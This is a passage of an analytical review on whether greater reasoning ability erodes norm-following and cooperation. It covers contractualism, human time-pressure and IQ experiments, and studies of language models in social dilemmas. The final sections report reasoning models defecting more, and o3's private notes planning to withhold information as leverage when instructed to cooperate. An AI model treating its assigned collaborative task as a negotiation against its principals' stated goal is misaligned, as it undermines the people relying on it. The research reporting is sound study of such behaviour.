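More ability should make an agent like this better at following norms, since it would recognise situations more accurately and know more local customs. A calculating agent would often conform too, because other people's disapproval matters even when the number of fingers makes no practical difference. But an agent that can deliberate with almost no effort might override its learned responses more often, and the theory partly depends on the claim that people seldom do so. Also, when Leibo and colleagues wrote, they could describe the most powerful AI systems as products of imitation, not reinforcement learning. Developers have since used reinforcement learning extensively to train reasoning models, which fit that description less well.

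### Rules as approximations of a bargain

People might not need general rules if they could negotiate over every conflict with full information and unlimited time. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat the agreement such negotiation would produce as the ideal, and rules as one of several ways to approximate it with less effort. Contractualism is the view that people should settle what to do by what they would agree to under fair conditions. "Resource-rational" means weighing the quality of an approximation against the effort it takes.

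The most direct method is to gather everyone affected and bargain. Imagining the bargain takes less effort, and asking what would happen if everybody acted in the same way takes less still. Applying a rule that stores the result of earlier bargains takes the least. Levine and colleagues suggest scoring an arrangement by multiplying together each person's gain over having no arrangement, as in John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. The agent then picks the method with the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty for the effort it takes.

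One of their examples is a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. Suppose the ban is worth 2 to each of two neighbours, for a score of 2 × 2 = 4. On New Year's Eve both would rather have a party, which is worth 3 to each, for a score of 3 × 3 = 9. Imagining the bargain takes 2 off the score, and applying the rule takes nothing off. On an ordinary night the bargain would only lead back to the ban, so bargaining scores 4 − 2 = 2 and the rule is better. On New Year's Eve bargaining scores 9 − 2 = 7, which is better than the rule's 4.

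If the agent doesn't know which kind of night it is, bargaining is worthwhile only when the chance of a special night is above 40 per cent. Reducing the burden of bargaining from 2 to 0.05 lowers that threshold to 1 per cent. The rule then hardly ever determines what the agent does, as we would expect if norms lapse when thinking becomes easy.

But besides computation, Levine and colleagues count the effort of finding out what other people want. They think that securing agreement on a large scale will remain slow and resource-intensive even for advanced AI. A police officer who hears the party can't work out by thinking harder whether the neighbours have agreed to it, but might find out with a phone call.

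Levine and colleagues tested the choice between methods on language models. They wrote 240 cases of the kind an AI agent might face, such as whether to open the protected file of a collaborator who can't be reached. In the easy half, breaking the rule would slightly benefit only the rule-breaker. In the hard half, it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. The models received one of four prompts, which asked for just an answer, reasoning from rules, a simulated bargain, or a choice between rules and bargaining based on how unusual the case was and what was at stake.

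Reasoning from rules took little computation and worked well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Simulated bargaining was almost perfect on both but produced the longest answers. Models that chose their own method fell in between, mostly using rules for the easy cases and bargaining more often for the hard ones. The smallest model, o4-mini, gained the most from choosing its own method.

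The researchers decided the correct answers according to the contractualist ideal, so the scores measure how well models can apply contractualism, not whether it is right. The even split also matters when deciding whether to let an agent make exceptions. When exceptions are half of all cases and the stakes are equal, Heiner's threshold is 1, and any agent whose judgment is better than chance should look for them. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time in both kinds of case has a ratio of 19, well above the threshold. But if owners would want only one protected file in a hundred opened, the threshold is 99, and the same agent should leave them all closed. Levine and colleagues call for tests on cases that reflect what agents actually encounter.

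### Being predictable to others

So far we have considered only how the rule affects the quality of the follower's own decisions, but other people also plan around it. Langlois (2019) describes social institutions as reducing the entropy of a game. Entropy here measures how evenly the players' behaviour is spread over the possible outcomes. If two drivers each choose a side at random, four combinations are equally likely and the entropy is 2 bits. If both always keep right, it is zero. The measure doesn't show whether an outcome is good, since a valley in which everyone always hunts hare also has zero entropy.

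Heiner thought that people are predictable only because they can't optimise. He argued that perfectly informed agents would respond to every small change in their circumstances, so an observer would struggle to find any pattern. That is plausible for someone deciding alone what to buy or when to plant, but less so in a coordination game, where the best reply to a settled convention is to follow it even when other circumstances change. On a road where everyone keeps right, perfect optimisers would keep right too, and oncoming drivers could predict that they would.

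Predictability matters in a different way where trust is involved. Suppose a customer gains 3 if a builder turns up on the agreed day and loses 9 if the builder doesn't. The customer should hire the builder only if the chance of turning up is above 75 per cent. The builder earns 5 from the job, but on three days in ten a last-minute job comes up that pays 7. A builder who judges each day on its merits, and never misjudges, would turn up 70 per cent of the time, so the customer hires somebody else. A builder known to keep every appointment gets the work and earns 5. Each broken appointment would have earned the builder an extra 2, but customers who expect broken appointments won't hire the builder, who then loses the whole 5.

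Faster thinking doesn't remove this advantage, because the customer still can't see the other offers. Better information might remove it. If both knew in advance which days would bring a better offer, they could make appointments only for the other days, and the builder would earn 5.6 a day on average without letting anyone down. So the rule partly makes up for what the customer doesn't know about the builder, and it would lose some of its value if agents could inspect one another's plans.

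Once hired, the builder can still gain 2 by going elsewhere, unless something such as a reputation is at stake. Drivers on a busy road need no such extra reason to follow the convention. Predictability therefore protects conventions more securely than it protects norms against taking advantage, since someone can want to be thought predictable without having a reason to be predictable.

The way people simplify their own preferences can affect how others treat them. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* studies players who sort outcomes into a few broad classes instead of ranking them finely. For someone deciding alone, this saves effort but sacrifices some accuracy. In a game, it also changes what other players expect. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, for example, a player who regards payoffs of 3 and 5 as equally "good" gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator. A partner who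 knew this would have less to fear from cooperating, but might still be tempted to defect.

*Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026), a project led by Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, suggests that AI agents may be easier to predict and trust if they reason about norms as people do. It cites a 2026 study by Tennant and colleagues in which four frontier models changed their moral judgements in 0 to 22 per cent of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. Someone relying on a model at the upper end of that range would need to know the order as well as the facts to predict its judgement. A fixed rule would remove that need, but so would a model at the lower end.

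### When the other agents improve too

Heiner's condition depends on the gap between an agent's competence and the difficulty of its problem. More competence narrows that gap when the problem is the weather, but it may not when the problem is other agents who are also becoming more competent. The clever suppliers in the previous section lost by thinking ahead, and would have done better with a fixed habit of staying with the first standard.

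Heiner's later work, as Araki explains it, also separates the quality of an agent's evidence from the agent's skill in using it. Suppose a warning sign appears in 90 per cent of real exceptions and 5 per cent of ordinary cases, making it 18 times as common in exceptions. An agent acts on 90 per cent of the warnings, but also acts by mistake in 10 per cent of the cases without one. The agent then acts about 5.9 times as often in exceptions as in ordinary cases. Richer evidence is often harder to interpret, so trying to use it can make decisions worse.

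Heiner proved, under certain conditions, that an agent's overall reliability keeps rising for a while after evidence becomes complicated enough to cause mistakes, and only then starts to fall. The most reliable agent therefore uses evidence slightly too complicated for it to read perfectly. If more capable agents respond to their abilities by using more complicated evidence, they will still make mistakes and still need some rules, though probably different ones.

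A simulated economy gives some support to this. In *Rational Heuristics?*, Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues modelled many firms competing while technology changed and the economy occasionally shifted in ways that could not be predicted from past data. When the firms replaced simple expectations with less naive ways of learning, neither the firms nor the economy as a whole did better. The result concerns forecasting rather than norms, and the better learners were still far from ideal reasoners. But it shows that a more sophisticated method doesn't necessarily do better when everyone's decisions keep changing what they are trying to predict.

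### When is the loss of a norm an improvement?

Heiner's theory is the most favourable to dropping the rule, because doing so raises an agent's expected payoff by definition once the agent passes the reliability threshold. But the calculation includes only the agent's own gains and losses, so the builder's first missed appointment would count as a success unless *l* also included the customers who will now go elsewhere.

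Under resource-rational contractualism, losing some rules would also be welcome, provided a better approximation of the bargain replaces them. The party goes ahead because the neighbours would agree to it. The builder who leaves for a better offer gains 2 while the customer ends up 12 worse off, so no fair bargain would allow the builder to leave, however cleverly the builder reasoned. Dropping the rule against leaving would go against the theory's own aims.

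In Simon's model, a person who recognizes which norms require altruism and stops following them has more offspring. But if everyone does this, the altruism disappears and everyone has fewer offspring. Simon's docile citizens would therefore be right to want everyone, themselves included, to keep following norms without checking whether doing so benefits them personally.

The two norms in Epstein's model are equally good, so the model gives no reason to prefer one or to regret losing either. Epstein does find thoughtless conformity frightening when the entrenched norm is discrimination, and in that case an agent that started thinking again might do some good. But it would have to do more than observe other agents, because even an agent that sees the whole ring perfectly still copies the majority in Epstein's model.

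Leibo and colleagues argue that a shared sense of what is appropriate helps people with different aims live together, so a society that lost it would need another way to settle conflicts. They recommend making good behaviour more habitual, because people don't always have the time or energy to think through the consequences. But they accept that disapproval can hold harmful customs in place as firmly as useful ones, and that nobody can change such a custom alone, so a reasoner who sees that a norm is bad still has to persuade enough other people.

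## Do people who think longer or score higher on intelligence tests cooperate less?

If people follow cooperative norms out of habit, they may cooperate less once they stop to think. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published evidence for this in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*. They argued that people's first impulse is to share and that reflection makes them greedier. Researchers have since made the same claim about language models.

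In one experiment by Rand and his colleagues, students played a public goods game once, in anonymous groups of four. Each had $4 and got back 50 cents of every dollar they put into the common pool. Some had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among those who kept to these limits, the hurried students contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money, according to *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017). Rand and his colleagues got a similar result with online workers, and also found that people who decided quickly tended to give more.

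### A habit carried over from daily life

Rand and his colleagues explain these results with the social heuristics hypothesis. People mostly deal with others they will meet again, so cooperating usually benefits them and becomes a habit. They bring the habit into the laboratory, where they play once, anonymously, with strangers. If they have time to think, they notice that the usual reasons for cooperating are missing. The hypothesis allows for people with selfish habits, whose daily lives reward selfishness. But it predicts that reflection in a game like this can lead people to keep more of their money, never less.

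Adam Bear and David Rand turned the idea into an evolutionary model in 2016. Players face a mix of one-shot games and games in which the other player can retaliate later. By default, they follow a habit of cooperating or defecting without knowing which kind of game they are in. They can find out by thinking, but the effort required varies randomly from game to game, so they think only when it is low enough.

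Suppose that cooperating in a one-shot game loses a player 1 point and gives the other player 4. In a game with a future, two cooperators get 3 points each, and any other pair gets nothing. If 60 per cent of games have a future, a habitual cooperator who thinks has a 40 per cent chance of discovering that the game is one-shot, and can then save 1 point by defecting. Thinking is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 0.4 points of effort. If the effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 point, these players think in 40 per cent of games. They cooperate in every game with a future and in 60 per cent of one-shot games.

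In this model, if 90 per cent of games have future consequences, players think in only 10 per cent of games and cooperate in 90 per cent of one-shot games. If thinking took no effort, they would never cooperate in one-shot games but would still cooperate in all the others. Better reasoners in the model therefore lose only their generosity towards people who can't repay or punish them.

*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* changes the assumption about effort and shows that the opposite type of player can also evolve. These players defect by habit but cooperate when they discover that a game has a future. Suppose thinking is effortless half of the time and impossible otherwise, and only one game in five has a future. When the players can't think, cooperating would on average lose them 0.8 points from one-shot games and gain them 0.3 from the others,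 so defecting is better. When they can think and the game has a future, cooperating gains them 1.5 points on average. In this population, more thinking leads to more cooperation.

Bear and Rand's result also holds under other changes to their model. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) allows deliberation to go wrong and intuition to pick up some clues about the situation. Deliberation still reduced cooperation in social dilemmas, but it could increase it in coordination games. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* extends the model to players who interact on networks.

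Critics object that the model excludes altruists, who would cooperate in a one-shot game even after working out that doing so loses them points. Selection removes these players because they earn less than those who defect. Yet many people do seem to behave this way, as the attempts to repeat the 2012 experiment show.

### Does hurrying people make them give more?

About half of the participants under time pressure in the 2012 experiments missed the deadline, and Rand and his colleagues left them out of the comparison. With everyone included, the difference is significant only when the two experiments are combined. To check the result, 21 laboratories in 12 countries repeated the student experiment with 3,596 people, following a plan that Rand had helped to write. The table shows how much more the hurried participants contributed, in percentage points.

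| | 2012 experiment | 21 replications |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone included** | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| **Only those who kept to the time limit** | 15.3 | 10.4 |

Excluding people who miss the deadline can create a difference where there is none. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and give 70 per cent of their money, the rest decide slowly and give 55 per cent, and hurrying changes nobody's decision. The group that has to wait contains both kinds and gives 60 per cent on average. If we drop everyone who missed the deadline, the hurried group contains only quick deciders and gives 70 per cent. Hurrying then seems to add 10 points although it had no effect. In the replications, 66 per cent of the hurried group missed the deadline, while only 7.5 per cent of those told to wait answered too soon.

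Including people who ignored the instruction dilutes its effect, but dilution can't easily explain a result this close to zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval reaches only 1.9 points in favour of hurrying. If the instruction affected only the 34 per cent who met the deadline, its effect on them would be at most about 5.5 points, roughly half of the difference in the bottom row. Bouwmeester and colleagues point out that for the full 10 points to be real, hurrying would have to make the people who missed the deadline less generous.

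The people who answered late still hurried. In all but one laboratory, the hurried group took 12 to 15 seconds on average and the other group took 22 to 34. So people who thought for about twice as long gave the same amount.

Rand's group also explained failures to find the effect by suggesting that people who often take part in such games learn that their everyday habits don't suit the games. According to *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, the effect had faded among American online workers, who by April 2013 reported having played a median of ten public goods games. But when Bouwmeester and colleagues left out everyone with experience of similar studies, the hurried group gave 2.2 points less than the others.

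Rand's 2016 review, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Besides deadlines, these studies used methods such as giving people a second mental task or asking them to trust their intuition. Where defecting always paid, people pushed towards intuition cooperated 17.3 per cent more. Where cooperating could pay, there was no significant difference. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts both results, and *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* had already argued for the second.

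The first result shrank as more experiments came in. Researchers later combined 82 experiments, including the 21 replications, and kept people who had ignored the instructions. Intuition raised cooperation by only 2.2 percentage points, and much of that came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason, where the increase was about 15 points. Without those six, the difference was 1 point, which a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to detect reliably. Those six may not be evidence about intuition at all, because people told to follow their heart can easily take this as a request to be nice.

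Rand replied that effects should be larger in experiments where more people met the deadline and understood the game. Across the 82 experiments, those with better compliance did not have significantly larger effects. *Is intuition really cooperative?* used a redesigned experiment that fixed the problem of missed deadlines, and found more cooperation under time pressure. Its researchers believed this was the first such evidence from outside Rand's circle, because none of the 12 earlier independent studies had found it.

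In other experiments, people cooperated less when they had less chance to think. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* put the deadline on the same screen as the instructions, so that people had no extra time to think while reading, and cooperation fell. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, people given a second mental task cooperated less in a game where players could punish each other. *Altruism, fast and slow?* pooled 22 experiments on simple gifts, with more than 12,000 people, and found an overall effect of intuition very close to zero.

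Capraro (2019) reviews this research in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* and suggests that intuition mainly serves self-preservation. On this view, people instinctively avoid being harmed, and they avoid harming others, especially when harming others could put themselves in danger. Whether intuition favours cooperation would then depend on how risky cooperation seems.

In the replications, participants who had to wait and then answered the questions about the rules correctly still contributed about 62 per cent of their money on average. They knew they would have earned more by keeping it. Bear and Rand's model has no people like this, but Bicchieri's altruist and norm-follower from the first section would both fit the description.

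We can't learn much about far better reasoners from these experiments, because 15 extra seconds of thought improves anyone's ability only slightly. Differences in ability between high and low scorers on reasoning tests are more lasting, and economists have compared how the two groups behave in longer games.

### Higher scores in games with a future

In a 2008 study, Garrett Jones compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test. Universities differ in many ways besides test scores, so this comparison can't show that ability caused the extra cooperation.

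*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) compared high and low scorers at one university, Warwick. Students first took a reasoning test in which they completed visual patterns. Two days later, the researchers put high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others without telling them why, and hardly anyone guessed. Each student then played a series of repeated games, with a new partner for each.

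In each round of their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 48 points each, two defectors got 25 each, and a lone defector got 50 while the other player got 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two players who cooperate until betrayed expect 192 points each, and someone who always defects against such a player expects 125. Defecting gains 2 points in the first round but loses far more in later ones.

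High and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. As the session went on, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent among the high scorers but stayed at about 40 per cent among the low scorers. The researchers also tried other games. The table shows what a player would gain or lose in the current round by breaking a settled pattern of cooperation.

| Game | Chance of another round | Breaking off | Difference between the groups |
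|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 75% | gains 2 | high scorers cooperate about twice as often |
| **Compromise game** | 75% | gains 4 | high scorers compromise more often |
| **Stag hunt** | 75% | loses 23 | none |
| **Battle of the sexes** | 75% | loses 25 or 48 | high scorers slightly quicker to coordinate |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 50% | gains 2 | little, with low cooperation in both groups |

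In the compromise game, both players can settle for 48 each, or one can insist on 52 and leave the other with 12. If both insist, each gets 10. In the battle of the sexes, the best arrangement is to take turns getting the larger payoff. Once players began taking turns, both groups kept to it equally well.

The high scorers' cooperation did not come from kindness. They did not cooperate more than the low scorers in the first round, or when the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, as they should have if kindness were the cause. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. Proto and colleagues also sorted students by personality, and found that agreeableness raised cooperation only temporarily.

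The shorter game also requires more trust. If each player either cooperates until betrayed or always defects, a 75 per cent chance of another round makes cooperating the better choice for a player who thinks the other is more than 16 per cent likely to cooperate. With a 50 per cent chance of another round, that threshold rises to 38 per cent. High scorers could presumably see that cooperating might still benefit them, but they mostly failed to establish cooperation.

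### How small mistakes undo cooperation

Proto and colleagues attribute the gap to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which people know a rule but don't apply it. In one task, participants see pairs of letters and numbers and must read out the item on the right if it is a letter. Occasionally a minus sign tells them to switch to the left. People with lower intelligence test scores ignore the sign more often, though they can state the rule when asked.

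In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rule is to keep cooperating with a cooperator, but players are always tempted to forget it because defecting earns 50 points. Low scorers defected more often than high scorers right after a round in which both players had cooperated. High scorers retaliated against defectors at least as reliably as low scorers did. The stag hunt has no such temptation, because a player who hunts hare while the other hunts stag loses points immediately.

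Small differences in how often players lapse can greatly affect cooperation, because one lapse can end it for the rest of the game. If each player lapses in 1 per cent of rounds, two players have a 92 per cent chance of completing four rounds without a lapse. If each lapses in 5 per cent, the chance is 66 per cent. Players who repeatedly meet partners who lapse may stop cooperating in the first round.

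Limited memory helped Neyman's automata cooperate, because they could not count to the last round, but it made cooperation harder for Warwick's students. The students did not know which round would be last, and those who lost track of their own strategy provoked retaliation.

*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a later experiment in Heidelberg on what happens when people of different ability play together. Participants played the same prisoner's dilemma, again with a 75 per cent chance of another round. Of the 214 participants, 108 played only with people in their own half of the test scores, and 106 played in mixed sessions.

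Over the first 20 repeated games, low scorers who played only with each other cooperated about 22 per cent less often than people in mixed sessions and earned 5.6 points less. High scorers who played only with each other cooperated about 10 per cent more often than people in mixed sessions and earned 2.5 points more. After that, the high scorers' advantage disappeared, but the low scorers' disadvantage remained. Average earnings were higher in the mixed sessions. Proto and colleagues conclude that low scorers learned to cooperate from high scorers. A person's cooperation therefore depended on the other players as well as on the person's own ability.

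This had a downside for high scorers. When grouped with lower scorers, they became harsher and were slower to return to cooperation after a partner defected. Proto and colleagues show that an evolutionary model predicts this harsher behaviour. When players make more mistakes carrying out their strategies, harsher strategies spread, especially constant defection. Constant defectors don't have to remember anything, and forgiving players have to forgive often when mistakes are common.

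In other experiments, players became more forgiving when a computer caused the mistakes by changing some of their moves at random. Proto and colleagues suggest this may be because punishing people for an accident outside their control can't make them more careful.

Players in these sessions didn't know how their partners had scored. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because high scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. Telling them also reduced coordination in a version of the battle of the sexes where the two payoffs were fairly close, because high scorers tried to force the outcome they liked best.

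### Chess players in the centipede game

Players in these repeated games did not know in advance which round would be the last. In the centipede game they do, and backward induction implies that the first player should stop at once. People who reason well often play closer to equilibrium in competitive games. For example, high scorers reach the equilibrium of the guessing game sooner when they play it repeatedly. If the same holds for the centipede game, the best reasoners should be the most likely to give up the gains from passing.

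Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested this in a 2009 field experiment with chess players, who practise looking ahead. Of the chess players who moved first, 69 per cent stopped immediately, including every grandmaster. Students playing one another rarely stop so early.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij then matched students with chess players in the laboratory. Students who faced chess players came much closer to stopping at once, although they were no better at backward induction than other students. A student who wants only money and suspects that a chess player will stop at the next move does best to stop first, and seeing this takes no long chain of reasoning.

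Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff repeated the test with world-class chess players and reported in 2011 that they almost never stopped at the first move, the opposite of the earlier result. The chess players also played Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. If each may add from 1 to 9, a player who brings the total to 90 can't lose, because the opponent must then leave it between 91 and 99. The same reasoning makes 80 a winning total, then 70, and so on down to 10.

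Many of the chess players solved Race to 100, so they could reason backwards. But those who did well at it were not systematically more likely to stop early in the centipede game. Race to 100 has one winner and no gains to share, and a player who reaches 90 can force a win regardless of what the opponent believes or wants. In the centipede game, the best move depends on what the other player is likely to do.

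Differences in what the players expected of one another could explain why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently, though neither experiment settles this. This explanation would also fit the results from Warwick and Heidelberg, where a partner could always retaliate in a later round, cooperation benefited even selfish players, and abler players were better at keeping it up. When there is a known last move and the partner is likely to stop, a selfish player with the same skill at following a plan through has a reason to stop first. When only money is at stake and nobody can retaliate, as in the public goods game, how people act on a correct calculation depends on how much they care about the others.

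Greater ability does not necessarily make people less trusting, even when they play only once. Proto and colleagues report that in a 2009 trust game study by Stephen Burks and colleagues, people with higher test scores sent more money as first movers. As second movers, they returned more than others did to partners who had sent a lot, and less to partners who had sent little. A selfish second mover would have returned nothing in either case.

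## Do language models that reason more cooperate less?

A few extra seconds of thought barely improve a person's reasoning, but researchers can make a language model either answer at once or write out long chains of reasoning first. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used this difference to test on language models what Rand, Greene and Nowak had claimed about people. In their games, reasoning was consistently associated with less cooperation. Later studies found that reasoning models do better than similar models that don't reason in one shared-resource game, and a comparison of 25 models found that which company made a model predicts its cooperation better than whether it reasons.

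### Reasoning switched on and off

Li and Shirado first put GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, in a public goods game with three other players. Each player could keep 100 points or contribute them all. Every 100 points contributed gave all four players 50 points each, the same rate as in the 2012 experiment.

When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, it contributed about 60 per cent less often, and with 15 steps it contributed in only 33 trials. Telling it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. Most of the drop came with the first few steps, so whether the model reasoned mattered more than how long it reasoned.

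They then compared five pairs of models released between May 2024 and April 2025. In each pair, one model answers directly and the other works through the problem at length first. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives 200. In the gift game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. The table shows how many times the models cooperated in 100 trials and how much they gave on average, first without reasoning and then with it.

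| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50 → 42 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking** | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47 → 30 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on** | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41 → 32 |
| **Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on** | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 50 → 10 |

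All fifteen differences are in the same direction, but their sizes vary widely. The last two rows are the cleanest comparisons because each tests one model with its thinking mode off and on, whereas OpenAI may have changed much besides reasoning between GPT-4o and o1. Thinking eliminated Qwen3-30B's cooperation in both dilemmas but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by only 4 and 6 points, so the effect must also depend on something else about the model. Even without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, although it gave away almost half its points in the gift game.

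Li and Shirado also tested whether the models would enforce a norm. In one game, a model that has given points to a partner and received nothing can give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. The reasoning versions punished less often in all five pairs. When the victim was a third player, three of the reasoning versions punished less often and two punished slightly more. For example, o1 punished in 59 trials, while GPT-4o did so in 98.

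In the last experiment, groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game without knowing how many there would be. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals appear to measure what a group gained beyond its starting points, since four players who always contributed would gain 4,000. In groups with two of each model, contributions began at about 57 per cent and settled below half. The o1 players earned more than their partners in the early rounds, but the GPT-4o players then contributed less and o1's advantage shrank.

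A good selfish reasoner might have done better than the o1 groups did. Suppose all four players contribute until somebody stops, after which nobody contributes. The player who stops gets 250 points instead of 200 in that round, then 100 in every later round. Contributing is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of another round is above one in three. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the o1 players made no mistake given what the others were doing. But unlike the high scorers in Warwick's repeated prisoner's dilemma, they never reached the better outcome of mutual cooperation.

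### A game with rewards and punishments

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer public goods game between January and March 2025. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. Each copy first chose one of two groups, then decided how much to contribute to that group's pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. In one of the groups, members could also spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the other player one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. If nobody spent anything on rewards or punishment, each player would end the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

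| Model | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
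| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The four models that answer directly all contributed more than any reasoning model. But OpenAI made every reasoning model in the table, and across the three rows for o3-mini, the average contribution rose as the model reasoned more, which contradicts the paper's title. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting come from a single run each, so neither the o3-mini trend nor the exact figures are secure.

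Contributing also wasn't enough to earn the o3-mini copies on the high setting a good payoff. Without sanctions, contributions of that size would have left each copy with about 47.5 tokens a round, but each ended up with 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o contributed only slightly more and had the highest payoff of all, because it never punished. People who played the original game in 2006 contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite.

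The models had to justify each decision, and the researchers used GPT-4o to sort the justifications. o1-mini's contributions collapsed over the 15 rounds. Its justifications mentioned Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than those of the models whose cooperation grew, and those models gave cooperative arguments 63 points more often than o1-mini did. In a group without sanctions, o1-mini reasoned that others had been contributing about 10 tokens and that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

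### When helping is free

In both of those studies, a contributor gives something up. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that sacrifice. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks worth $10,000 each. Every task requires four pieces of information, most of which other copies hold. The copies can request, send and submit without limit, and a copy keeps any piece it sends, so it loses nothing by sending. Their instructions are to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue. A simple program that requests everything it needs, sends everything anyone asks for and submits immediately completes 204 tasks.

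OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, completed 17 per cent as many, while the smaller o3-mini, released three months earlier, completed 50 per cent. The abstract presents this as a weaker model cooperating better than a stronger one.

Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out where the models went wrong. In one version, the system requested every missing piece, so the models only had to send the requested pieces and submit finished tasks. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the models only had to ask and submit. The scores are percentages of the 204 tasks.

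| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 |

The middle column comes closest here to measuring willingness to help, and o3 and o3-mini score almost the same on it. The inversion therefore disappears when both receive the same requests. It's odd that o3-mini did so much worse when the system made requests for it, since in ordinary play it truthfully sent 95 pieces for every 100 requests it received. Yadav and colleagues interpret the low score as withholding or delay. Perhaps o3-mini could handle the few requests its copies made of one another but not a large number of automatic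 ones. In ordinary play it exchanged about four messages per finished task, compared with 29 for o3.

Across the eight models, the more capable ones didn't tend to finish fewer tasks either. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation between these ratings and the number of finished tasks was 0.16. With only eight models, that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study can't rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

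The models do divide sharply by company. When requests were automatic, all four OpenAI models scored 30 per cent or less and the other four scored 70 per cent or more. Reasoning can't explain that split, because the low-scoring group includes GPT-4.1-mini, which answers directly, and the high-scoring group includes DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that never contributed in Li and Shirado's public goods game.

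The private notes that o3 wrote before each turn suggest that it understood the task but treated it as a negotiation. In 39 per cent of them it planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote anything similar. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent nearly tripled the number of tasks that o3 completed, to about 100, and spelling out the best policy in three short steps raised the number by 83 per cent. So o3 mostly lacked a reason to send information, rather than the ability to send it.

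### A shared resource that reasoning helps to preserve

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a renewable resource. In the fishing version, five agents decide each month how much to take from a lake, and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons. The agents can therefore take a total of 50 tons from a full lake every month indefinitely, but if they take everything, there will be no fish to catch in later months.

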